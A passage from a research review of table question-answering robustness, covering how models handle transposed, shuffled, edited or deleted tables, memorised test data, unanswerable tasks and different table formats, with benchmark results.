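|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 79.8 | 24.5 | −55.4 | −43.1 |
| OmniTab | 82.2 | 24.4 | −57.8 | −41.7 |
| TAPAS | 71.8 | 10.8 | −61.0 | −46.8 |
| Binder | 67.6 | 15.7 | −51.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 54.5 | −17.3 | – |
| Llama 2 | 61.1 | 30.5 | −30.6 | – |

TAPAS could still have answered correctly, because each answer was in a single cell that it could select. But it had learned from tables with the header across the top. Fine-tuning on transposed tables recovered 12 to 16 points for the three models, so a lack of such examples explains part of the loss. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues suggest that closing the rest of the gap may require a different architecture or more varied tables in pre-training.

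Binder lost three times as much as GPT-3.5, although it uses GPT-3.5 to write its queries. A query for the "Runner-up" column fails on the transposed finals table, where the columns have names like "2011" and "2013". A working query looks odd:

```
SELECT "2013" FROM finals WHERE "Year" = 'Runner-up'
```

In *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) found the same contrast with 837 questions from WikiTableQuestions. When GPT-3.5 answered directly from the text, transposition lowered its accuracy from 59.5% to 51.1%. When it worked as an agent that wrote Python, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 12.5%. In one example, the agent's code tried to select a column named "Position", but transposition had moved that label into the first column.

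They then asked GPT-3.5 whether tables needed transposing. It was right about 93.4% of the ordinary tables but only 32.5% of the transposed ones, because its answer was usually no. But when they showed it a table's first row and first column and asked which would make better headings, it chose correctly for 97.4% of the ordinary tables and 94.8% of the transposed ones. The model could evidently recognise headings from their meaning, but it didn't use this ability to work out the table's orientation.

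An older model, GPT-3, made a related mistake in *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, by Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023). They gave it JSON tables and asked which column contained a given value. Transposing the tables reduced its score from 65% to zero, and it often answered with the former header. For the finals table, it would answer that Japan is in the "Runner-up" column when "Runner-up" is now a row. That answer misdescribes the layout, but a model that still connects Japan with "Runner-up" has the information it needs to answer most questions about the finals.

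Later language models lose much less. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NeedleInATable*, tested simple lookups on 250 WikiTableQuestions tables in their normal orientation and on 250 transposed ones:

| Lookup accuracy (%) | Markdown | Markdown, transposed | HTML | HTML, transposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
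| TableGPT2 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| StructLLM | 58.7 | 25.9 | 46.7 | 29.7 |

The questions for the two orientations are not matched, so differences of a point or two mean little. But StructLLM, a model fine-tuned on structured data, lost more than half its accuracy in Markdown, while DeepSeek-R1 lost almost none. TableGPT2, another model with special training on tables, lost 16 points in Markdown and none in HTML. One possible reason is that Markdown always treats the top line as the header, whereas HTML can label a header cell anywhere in the table.

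Transposing a table doesn't necessarily make it harder to read. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic tables of 256 cells either row by row or column by column, with each column's header beside its values. The column-by-column version resembles a transposed table, in which every line starts with its label. They tested two Qwen models with three billion parameters and Phi-3.5 Mini, which is similar in size.

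On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, writing the table row by row gave accuracy 42 to 54 points higher than writing it column by column. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, writing column by column was better by 35 to 59 points. The type of error also depended on the table's shape and the order in which it was written. When one Qwen model read the wide tables row by row, its answer came from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4% of the time. When it read the tall tables column by column, it usually chose the right column but the wrong row.

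The column-by-column version worked only when headers were next to their values. In a separate test with 16 table shapes, accuracy averaged 36.4% with each header beside its column and 6.0% with all the headers listed together at the top. Small models thus seem to connect items that are close together in the text but struggle when they have to match them by counting positions. If larger models share this weakness to some degree, transposing a very wide table could help them. The heavy losses in FREB-TQA would then come mostly from the systems' training on the usual table layout.

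Orientation also affects how hard a table is to find. *TableSeek* transposed every table in its 2026 benchmark, and retrieval became much harder for all the methods it compared. Its own search agent took an average of 7.7 steps, up from 6.2.

### Finding errors in different parts of a table

A controlled test with newer models gave different results for row position. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find "critical rows", the rows whose errors could affect the answer to a question. The errors included missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats. The test used 60 human-reviewed examples from RADAR, a 2025 benchmark of imperfect tables.

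Zhang, Fan and colleagues kept the critical rows together and moved the block to five positions, from the front of the table to the back. They repeated this with three orders of the remaining rows, producing 900 versions in all. The contents, the question and the correct answer stayed the same. The team measured complete discovery, the share of versions in which a model listed every critical row, even if it also listed sound rows.

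| Complete discovery (%) | Front | Second | Middle | Fourth | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 60.6 |

All three models did better when the errors were at the back. GPT-5 Mini gained 16.7 points from front to back (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 26.9), and the intervals for the other two models also exclude zero. But only GPT-5 Mini improved each time the errors moved further back. MiniMax-M2.5 made its whole gain between the first and second positions, so its results look more like a penalty for errors at the very front than an advantage for errors at the end.

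A second experiment varied the spacing of the critical rows, using the 59 examples with more than one. If *x* is a row's position on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), and there are *k* critical rows, then

*mean position = (1/k) × Σ x*

*spacing = (1/k) × Σ (distance to the nearest other critical row)*

Zhang, Fan and colleagues compared three spacings while holding the mean position constant within each comparison. Between the closest and widest spacings, complete discovery fell from 72.3% to 56.1% for Qwen Plus, from 59.3% to 49.7% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 54.2% to 46.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

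Part of this fall comes from the strict score. Between the closest and widest spacings, the average share of critical rows that Qwen Plus found dropped by only 4.8 points, from 81.8% to 77.0%. A follow-up with 41 WikiSQL tables, each with three missing values, shows why the two measures differ. When the critical rows were together, Qwen-Turbo found 82.1% of them and listed all three in 80.5% of the versions, so it usually found all of them or none. When they were far apart, it found 73.7% of them and listed all three in 48.0% of the versions, compared with about 40% if it had found each row independently at that rate. Spreading the rows out makes them somewhat harder to find and also makes a model more likely to find some and miss others.

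Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect without a table. They gave a small Qwen model a list of labelled values and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values in each group, its accuracy was 33% when each group's values were together and 11% when they were fully interleaved. In *Needle Threading* (2024), a test of retrieval from very long texts, models also found items more easily when they were close together.

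Position has a less consistent effect than spacing. In the WikiSQL follow-up, the smaller Qwen3-8B model scored 60.2% at the front, 52.8% in the middle and 64.2% at the back. When the three main models could inspect the table with Python, the gain from front to back shrank to between 3.3 and 7.2 points, and the loss from wide spacing shrank to between 2.1 and 3.8 points. The confidence intervals for all of these gains and losses include zero. Smaller effects are to be expected, because code that checks every row for a missing value finds the same rows in any order.

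### Why the two tests point in opposite directions

Systems in FREB-TQA did best when the relevant row was near the top of the table, while models in the study by Zhang, Fan and colleagues did worst when the relevant rows were there. The tests differ in at least four ways, so the results don't contradict each other.

In a lookup, the question usually names something in the correct row, so a model can find the row by matching words. To find an error, it has to compare values across rows, because an outlier or an odd date format is only odd relative to the others. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches an error in the first few rows, it has not yet processed the values that would make the error stand out. This would explain the penalty for errors in the first rows, but neither experiment tests it.

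The systems are also from different generations, since FREB-TQA covers fine-tuned models and GPT-3.5. But current models still seem to favour the top of the table in lookups. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on 2,489 cell lookups in images of 50 spreadsheets. Accuracy was generally highest near the top left and fell towards lower rows and later columns, even for the strongest models, though it recovered slightly at the bottom edge for several of them. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because nobody moved the cells, and the lower rows may be harder to read for other reasons. It still makes the age of the models a less convincing explanation than the task.

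Table length could matter too. The tables in FREB-TQA's structural tests have about 12 rows on average. In the other study, neighbouring rows are about 0.8% of the table's length apart, which implies tables of roughly 120 rows. At such lengths, models often use information at the beginning and end of a text better than information in the middle (the "lost in the middle" effect). Wang, Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in tables of up to 32 rows and columns, in models including GPT-4o. But the models had to find the cell at a given row and column number, and the first and last rows may be the easiest to count to.

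*Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the "lost in the middle" effect to the tasks a model learns from. Some tasks reward long-term memory of a whole text, others reward short-term memory of its latest part, and models trained on both kinds developed the full effect. A model could therefore favour either end of a table, depending on which kind of memory the question requires. However, MiniMax-M2.5 did about as well in the middle as at the back, which fits neither this effect nor a simple preference for the end.

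The fourth difference is the order of the question and the table in the prompt. FREB-TQA's prompt for GPT-3.5 puts the question first, as TAPAS and TAPEX do, so the top rows are closest to the question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues put the table first when they had models answer questions directly. If their prompts for finding errors use the same order, the last rows were closest to the question, and models in both studies may simply have done better with rows near it. Running both tasks on the same tables, with the question before the table and then after it, would show how much of the reversal comes from the order of the prompt.

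## Tests that change or remove the evidence, to detect shortcuts

A system that ignored the table and recited memorised answers would have a robustness accuracy of 100% even if researchers shuffled the rows, transposed the table or renamed its headers. To distinguish this system from one that reads the table, researchers also have to edit the table so that the correct answer changes, or remove the cells that determine the answer.

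Suppose the finals in the example table were real and well known. Here is how three imaginary systems would answer "Which city hosted the most recent final?" from four versions of the table:

| System | Original | 2017 row on top | 2015 changed to 2019 | No Year column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the years | Kyoto | Kyoto | Accra | Can't tell |
| Recites from memory | Kyoto | Kyoto | Kyoto | Kyoto |
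| Returns the last host | Kyoto | Accra | Kyoto | Kyoto |

All three systems answer correctly on the original table. Moving the 2017 row exposes the system that returns the last host listed, but the one that answers from memory is still correct. Changing the date of the Accra final exposes both. Deleting the Year column does too, because a careful reader could no longer be sure which final came last.

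These edits can't replace the earlier tests, because a system might respond correctly to a new year and still fail whenever somebody reorders the columns. Let *M(Q, T)* be the system's output, *d* a change that preserves the meaning and *e* an edit that changes the answer. A system that uses the table properly has to be both stable and sensitive:

*M(Q, d(T)) = Answer(Q, T)*

*M(Q, e(T)) = Answer(Q, e(T)), where Answer(Q, e(T)) ≠ Answer(Q, T)*

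If the edit removes the evidence, there is no correct answer and the system should decline to give one.

### Deleting cells or the whole table

In FREB-TQA, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues ran removal tests on 2,101 questions that require a calculation or comparison, 1,562 of them from WikiTableQuestions and 539 from TAT-QA. In one test they deleted the cells needed for the answer. In the other they replaced the whole table with a single cell containing "None". The scores show how often each system still gave the original answer, so after a deletion a low score is better:

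| System | WikiTableQuestions | Cells deleted | Table deleted | TAT-QA | Cells deleted | Table deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.3 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| OmniTab | 58.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| TAPAS | 47.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| Binder | 45.7 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 37.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 36.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.9 | 11.9 | 7.4 | – | – | – |

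With the relevant cells removed, GPT-3.5 still gave the original answer to 16.5% of the WikiTableQuestions questions. With no table at all, the figure was 7.0%, so the remaining cells added more than nine percentage points. They may have helped the model recall a Wikipedia page, but some of those answers were probably legitimate. A language model had chosen which cells counted as relevant, and three people who checked 100 of its choices agreed only moderately on whether the deletion made the question unanswerable (a kappa of 0.53). The gaps left by deletion can also reveal the answer. If someone blanks the two Norway cells in the Winner column, a system that counts the gaps will still answer that Norway won two finals.

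The score without a table doesn't measure only memory either. TAPEX scored highest, at 8.8%, although it is far smaller than GPT-3.5 and can hardly have memorised more of Wikipedia. It was fine-tuned on this dataset, so it may have learned which answers are common, such as small numbers for "how many" questions.

Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues found that every TAT-QA question that TAPEX and OmniTab still answered correctly after the relevant cells were deleted had the answer "2019". TAPEX scored 9.7% with the full table and 5.4% without those cells, so guessing "2019" could account for more than half of its full-table score. GPT-3.5 and Binder, which were not fine-tuned on TAT-QA, scored almost nothing without the relevant cells.

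TAPAS had the lowest scores on WikiTableQuestions after both deletions, and Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues conclude that it relies most on the cells. However, TAPAS answers by selecting cells, so it cannot output a name that isn't in the table, even if it has memorised that name.

A separate test suggests that TAPAS relied on shortcuts more than the other systems did. In a sorted table, the last row is often a good guess for a question like "Who received the fewest votes?" Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues moved the relevant rows to random positions and measured how many answers changed between right and wrong. Moving rows disturbs most systems to some extent, so they compared results for questions that involve a comparison and questions that don't. Losing the sorted order should hurt only the first kind.

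For TAPAS, 11.0% of the answers to comparison questions changed, compared with 4.0% of the answers to other questions, a gap of 7 points. Llama 2 had a gap of 4.2 points, and the remaining four systems had gaps of 0.2 to 1.4 points. Because every gap is above zero, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues conclude that all six systems use such shortcuts. But if the two kinds of question were about equally common, the margin of error on each gap would be roughly 3 points, so there is good evidence of shortcuts only for TAPAS and, less securely, Llama 2.

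### Editing values so that the answer changes

FREB-TQA also has 2,006 questions for which annotators edited the table's values. They cut each table down to the cells needed for the calculation, then changed one or two values to make two versions, one that changes the answer and one that keeps it the same. In one election table, raising Olsson's votes from 4 to 361 makes Leslie the candidate with the fewest votes.

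If a system was right before such an edit and repeats its old answer afterwards, it goes from right to wrong. The variation percentage includes these losses along with any gains, so the losses can't be larger than it. This gives a lower bound:

*share of correct answers that followed the edit ≥ (accuracy before − variation percentage) / accuracy before*

The results for WikiTableQuestions are:

| System | Accuracy before | Variation, same answer | Variation, new answer | Followed the edit, at least |
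|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 48.0 | 5.7 | 30.0 | 38% |
| OmniTab | 54.7 | 4.8 | 26.5 | 52% |
| TAPAS | 48.6 | 3.8 | 16.4 | 66% |
| Binder | 50.9 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 8.8 | 23.2 | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 33.9 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 4% |

Edits that kept the correct answer the same changed 5.7% of TAPEX's results, so tests using only these edits would make it look very stable. Edits that changed the correct answer changed 30.0% of its results. This doesn't prove that TAPEX was repeating old answers, because it may have recalculated and made a mistake. Counting how often its wrong answers matched the old ones would settle the question, but Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues don't report this. Binder and TAPAS, which leave the calculation to ordinary code, followed the edits best.

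Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, studied both structural and value changes. They tested twelve open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, released between July 2023 and April 2024. Six had fewer than 10 billion parameters and six had more than 40 billion. They used 204 questions from WikiTableQuestions, 1,668 questions from TAT-QA, and 1,225 claims from SciTab, which are checked against tables from scientific papers.

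For 141 of the WikiTableQuestions questions, they also changed the cell that contained the answer. GPT-3.5 supplied a plausible false value, so that a table might give Beijing instead of Bangkok as the venue of the 1998 Asian Games. Two other versions had the string "r@nD0m v@1u3" in the cell or left out the answer altogether. These are the average accuracies:

| Version of the table (accuracy, %) | WikiTableQuestions, large models | Small models | TAT-QA, large models | Small models |
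|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 25 | 33 | 20 |
| Columns swapped | 35 | 25 | 31 | 17 |
| Rows swapped | 30 | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Transposed | 32 | 20 | 31 | 18 |
| Transposed, columns swapped | 24 | 15 | 29 | 16 |
| Transposed, rows swapped | 31 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Plausible false value | 21 | 14 | – | – |
| Random string | 14 | 10 | – | – |
| Answer removed | 7 | 3 | – | – |
| No table | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

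On WikiTableQuestions, the large models lost 1 to 6 points from row swaps, column swaps or transposition alone. They lost about 14 points when a false value replaced the answer, even though the new answer was in the same cell as the old one. The structural tests alone would have made these models look much better.

Memory, an obvious explanation for the loss, can't be the only one. If it were, replacing Bangkok with Beijing should reduce accuracy as much as replacing it with a random string, but accuracy was 7 points lower with the string. Presumably the models were less likely to give an answer that looked like a data error.

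Some of the false values may also have made the reference answer wrong. If a question asks for the highest attendance and the edit lowers that figure, another cell can become the correct answer. For *GLEAN*, a set of checks for small table models, Wang (2026) collected 1,000 human judgments of automatically altered examples. Most paraphrases and renamed headers kept the original label valid, but swapped table values rarely did. Wang's swaps also replaced values mentioned in the question, so they differ from those of Bhandari and colleagues, but automatic edits of this sort need checking.

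The published variation percentages are also odd. For the large models and the plausible false values, the figure is 40%, close to the 41% expected if success on the edited table were unrelated to success on the original (0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.21). The figures for the random string are also close to the values expected in that case, but those for swapped rows are far from them. The analysis may have paired the wrong questions. The average accuracies don't depend on the pairing, so they are safer to rely on.

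### False facts in a football database

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested newer models with a database of football transfers. They made a second version in which capitals, stadiums, players' birthplaces and other facts were false but consistent with one another. They created 214 questions for each version from the same templates. In the prompt, they gave the model the relevant rows along with some others and told it to use only these tables.

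| Accuracy, real → false facts | Lookup in one table | Lookup across tables | Reasoning over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

False facts barely affected the three newer models in this table when a question required reading only one cell. Llama 3.1, from 2024, lost 20 points even on these questions. All four models lost accuracy when a question required connecting several tables or working out which transfer came last. Wang and Liu read many of the explanations behind the changed results and found that models often began to justify their answers with real-world knowledge.

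That supports their view that models rely more on memory when the reasoning gets harder. But the samples are small. Gemini's losses in the two harder groups amount to five and four questions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's to eight and fourteen. Wang and Liu also chose the players and clubs separately for each copy of the database, so some false-fact questions may simply have been harder. They plan to ask the questions without any tables. That would show which facts each model had already memorized.

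### Have models memorised the test tables?

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that scores on WikiTableQuestions may be inflated because the models learned Wikipedia content in training. Without a table, the large models they tested answered 6% of its questions correctly, compared with 1% on TAT-QA and none on SciTab. In FREB-TQA, GPT-3.5 also scored higher without a table on WikiTableQuestions (7.0%) than on TAT-QA (0%).

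Memorisation would produce this contrast, but so could a difference in how easy the answers are to guess. Many WikiTableQuestions answers are small counts, while TAT-QA often requires an exact financial figure. On SciTab, which has three possible labels, random guessing should be right about a third of the time, but the models scored only 10% to 13% even with the table. This suggests that they often failed to produce a label in the expected form, so their score of zero without the table is not evidence that they hadn't seen the data.

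A score of 6% is also low compared with similar tests on text. In *LastingBench* (2025), GPT-4o answered 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia articles, without seeing the articles. GPT-4o is stronger than the models Bhandari and colleagues tested, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also answered 26%. Counting rows in an obscure table probably depends less on well-known facts than answering HotpotQA questions does. However, a model may need the headers and first few rows to recall a page, and a test that removes the whole table would miss this kind of recall.

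Searching for a word-for-word copy can miss them too. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead. A model has to fill in a masked cell or pick the genuine row from five candidates. For the finals table, it might see the 2013 row without the runner-up and choose among five combinations of missing values.

Silvestri and colleagues found signs of prior exposure in four of eight public datasets. Five models that could not reproduce a single row of Adult, a census dataset, still beat chance on questions about it. General knowledge about people's ages and jobs might help with those questions, so beating chance is weak evidence of exposure. The researchers therefore compared these results with results on versions in which they had resampled the columns or disguised the names and values. Accuracy on data about the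 Titanic's passengers fell substantially when they disguised it, but disguising it would also make general knowledge useless. The method can't show that a model has never seen a dataset, or how much exposure raised its score. All eight datasets are for classification rather than question answering.

Among papers on language models for tables, *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) identified only one that explicitly examined contamination.

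*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides the most recent general evidence of leakage. It gave four public base models a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions with their answers, including 96% of the programming test HumanEval and 85% of the science test OpenBookQA. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero. When the researchers counted every leaked example as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. Exposure therefore varies widely between models of the same year. None of the 20 benchmarks is a table QA dataset, so these results don't establish a leakage rate for WikiTableQuestions.

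Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect the 35 forms of each example in ToRR to limit the effect of memorisation, because a model that has memorised an exact string should fail when the format changes. This is a reasonable defence against memorised strings, but it would not help with well-known facts, which a model can recall whatever the table's format.

### Questions that no longer have an answer

TrustDABench, published by Shi and colleagues in August 2026, includes 1,205 tasks that were edited to make them unanswerable. Five of the seven kinds of edit delete something necessary, such as a column, some values or a whole file. The other two create conflicts. In the finals table, for example, a second entry for 2013 could name Japan as runner-up instead of Ghana. Or the Runner-up column could be renamed "Winner", so that the table has two columns with that name and Norway has either two wins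 or one, depending on the column.

A language-model judge gives 1 point if the model declines to answer or asks for clarification, and correctly identifies the problem. A response that notices the problem but offers a speculative answer anyway gets half a point. Everything else gets zero, including a response with no usable answer. These are the averages over the two source datasets:

| Model | Refusal score (%) |
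|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04 |

Even GPT-5.5 failed to give a valid full or partial refusal on about two thirds of the tasks. The pooled score for all eight models was 16.49% when something was missing and 0.46% when the evidence conflicted.

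One likely reason for this difference is that missing data often causes an error, while conflicting data doesn't. Code that selects a deleted column stops with an error. If two columns have the same header, pandas normally renames the second one when it loads the file, and code that uses the first still runs. Shi and colleagues similarly report that once a model finds a calculation that runs, it usually continues without checking whether the data supports it. On one of the two datasets, 74.8% of the failures they examined were answers that gave no sign of a problem.

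These failures differ from the recitation that worried Bhandari and colleagues, because the agents usually did calculate something from the files, but from the wrong or insufficient evidence. Prompts that warned the models about possible defects improved the scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but the scores remained low. Many users would want the models to handle defects without such a warning.

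The more stable models were not consistently better at refusing, either. When Shi and colleagues changed only the form of the data, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most stable of the eight models, while GPT-5.5, the best at refusing, ranked sixth in stability.

### Combining the two kinds of test

A good result rules out only the shortcuts that the chosen edits can expose. If a system keeps its answer when a table's form changes and updates it when the facts change, it can't be reciting that answer, guessing a common value or always choosing the same position. It could still be matching the question's words to the headers. Only renaming a header would reveal this, because word matching finds the right cell after any shuffle and returns whatever value it contains.

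A wrong answer to an edited table is also ambiguous, because the system may have relied on memory, miscalculated or rejected a strange value. Researchers can narrow this down by first asking the question without the table, then checking whether the wrong answer matches the one the model gave then.

Both results also need to come from the same questions. FREB-TQA tests reordering with lookup questions and removal with questions that require reasoning, so its two sets of scores are for different tasks. Even with the same questions, separate averages don't show how often a system passes both tests on one question. Suppose a system keeps 70% of its correct answers after a shuffle and gives the new answer after 60% of the edits that change it. The share of questions on which it does both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Neither Bhandari and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report that share,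 although both applied the two kinds of change to questions from the same datasets.

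## The same table in many formats

Somebody who gives a table to a language model often has no strong reason to prefer one serialization over another. Here are the first two finals in Markdown:

```
| Year | Host | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lisbon | Norway | Chile | 3–1 |
| 2013 | Oslo | Chile | Ghana | 2–0 |
```

And here they are in JSON:

```
[{"Year": 2011, "Host": "Lisbon", "Winner": "Norway", "Runner-up": "Chile", "Score": "3–1"},
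 {"Year": 2013, "Host": "Oslo", "Winner": "Chile", "Runner-up": "Ghana", "Score": "2–0"}]
```

Both strings contain the same ten values. Markdown gives the five labels once, while JSON repeats them in every row. If a model answers correctly from one string and wrongly from the other, a benchmark that uses only one format partly measures how well the format suits the model.

### Thirty-five versions of each example

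ToRR, a 2025 benchmark by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, varies the format more widely than most benchmarks. Its ten datasets include WikiTableQuestions, financial questions, claims to check against a table, and tasks that ask for a written description. It uses 100 examples from each dataset (79 from one) and writes each table in seven formats: Markdown, CSV, JSON, HTML, Python code for a dataframe, a flat string with numbered rows like TAPEX's input, and a sequence of cells separated only by spaces.

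They used each of these with the table unchanged and with one of four structural changes: reordered rows, reordered columns, transposition or extra empty rows. They tested 14 models, most of them from 2024, and these are some of the results:

| Model | Average score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.65 |
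| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model, the gap between the best and worst scores on the same example averaged 0.30.

Yet the average scores hardly depended on the format. No model's overall score differed by more than 0.06 between its best and worst serialization, and the structural changes raised or lowered overall scores by about 0.03. No serialization was consistently best. Even the bare sequence of cells did not score dramatically worse, although it doesn't mark where one cell ends and the next begins, so "New Zealand South Korea" could be two cells or four. Presumably the models often work out the columns from the contents.

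A small invented example shows how averages can stay still while individual answers change:

| Question | Markdown | CSV | JSON | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the runner-up in 2013? | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| How many finals did Norway win? | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Which city hosted the 2015 final? | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| What was the score in 2017? | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

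This model's accuracy is 75% in every format, so switching formats would not improve it. But it gets each question wrong in at least one format, so its robustness score is zero.

A score based on 35 versions is severe, because independent failures on just 1% of the versions would be enough to produce the 0.70. A low ToRR score can therefore occur even when failures are rare in any one format, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe the models as strikingly brittle.

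Format can still matter to a particular model even though no single format is best. On one fact-checking dataset, the scores of all three Llama 3.1 models varied by 0.20 to 0.23 between formats, while those of the Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek models varied by 0.03 to 0.08. Averaging over models and datasets partly cancels out such effects.

The instability also affects rankings. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ranked the 14 models using one randomly chosen version, repeated this with other versions, and measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. On the financial questions, agreement was only 0.35 with one version but reached 0.93 when each ranking used eleven. Across the datasets, 50 examples in two versions gave rankings about as reliable as 100 examples in one. This is useful for benchmark builders because writing existing tables in a second format takes much less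 work than collecting new questions.

### Shuffled tables and newer models

*MMTU* found that shuffling a table's rows lowered average performance, shuffling its columns instead lowered it further, and shuffling both lowered it the most. It tested two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and two chat models, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3. It left the three leftmost columns in place because they are likely to contain the names or keys that identify each row.

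Column order mattered more, which agrees with the lookup tests in FREB-TQA. Another of the benchmark's tests may explain why. When models such as GPT-4o had to retrieve one cell from a large table, accuracy was 81% with 50 rows and 5 columns but 43% with 5 rows and 50 columns. A model that already struggles to keep track of many columns could easily do worse when they appear in an unfamiliar order.

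Sample size may explain part of the disagreement with ToRR. *MMTU* has 28,136 questions, while ToRR has fewer than 1,000 examples for each model. If a shuffle switched 10% of a model's answers between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 2 points with 1,000 questions and 0.4 points with 28,136. A steady one-point loss would therefore be obvious in *MMTU* but hard to distinguish from chance in ToRR, although ToRR gains some precision from repeating each change in seven serializations.

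The tables and tasks differ too. ToRR uses tables small enough to fit in a prompt with several worked examples, whereas *MMTU*'s tables average 2,659 rows and 11 columns. Only 1,793 of its questions are table QA. The others include finding columns related by arithmetic and reshaping a table with code. In a few tasks, the answer is a column's index number. Shuffling the columns changes that number, so the reference answer has to change with it or a correct response will count as wrong.

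The decline is therefore good evidence that strong 2025 models were still sensitive to order in large tables. It is weaker evidence about short questions on small tables, for which ToRR's finding of no consistent effect is more relevant.

### HTML, JSON or Markdown?

Models have become less sensitive to table format. In *MMTU*, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 performed about equally well with Markdown, CSV and JSON, but worse with HTML. The two chat models did better with JSON, which *MMTU* attributes to the label that JSON puts beside every value.

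*TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON gave slightly higher accuracy than Markdown or LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers) and helped with lookups, but did worse on questions that require an ordered calculation across several rows. Repeating the labels makes each row longer, which puts the values needed for a calculation further apart. The weaker result on calculations fits the earlier evidence that small models connect items better when they are close together.

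HTML came last in *MMTU* but did well in several other comparisons. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on tables from telecom documents, HTML was the best format for most models, although Markdown used 42% fewer tokens and Llama models did slightly better with it. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents that searched a collection of documents were more accurate with HTML than with Markdown. The differences were mostly modest, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

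*TableEval* (2025) suggests why HTML does well on such tables. Three models scored about 2 points higher with HTML or LaTeX than with Markdown, mainly because of questions about the table's structure, such as which cells had merged. Ordinary Markdown can't record that a cell spans two columns, as HTML can. Converting to Markdown therefore removes evidence needed for those questions and doesn't preserve the table's meaning, so a wrong answer isn't a failure of robustness. With a flat table like the finals, every format can carry the same information, and HTML's extra tags only make the string longer.

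### A comparison of six formats

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested this more systematically. They propose a format, also called LTEM, that adds a few marks to Markdown to show merged cells. For example, a cell containing "<<" is merged with the cell on its left.

They generated 1,089 synthetic tables, more than half of them with merged cells, and 4,356 questions. Five models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) answered every question three times in each of six formats. The same models also answered one question on each of 515 real tables from HiTab, a dataset of tables with nested headers. An invalid answer is one that the scoring program could not parse:

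| Format | Accuracy, synthetic (%) | Invalid (%) | Refused (%) | Tokens per synthetic table | Accuracy, HiTab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
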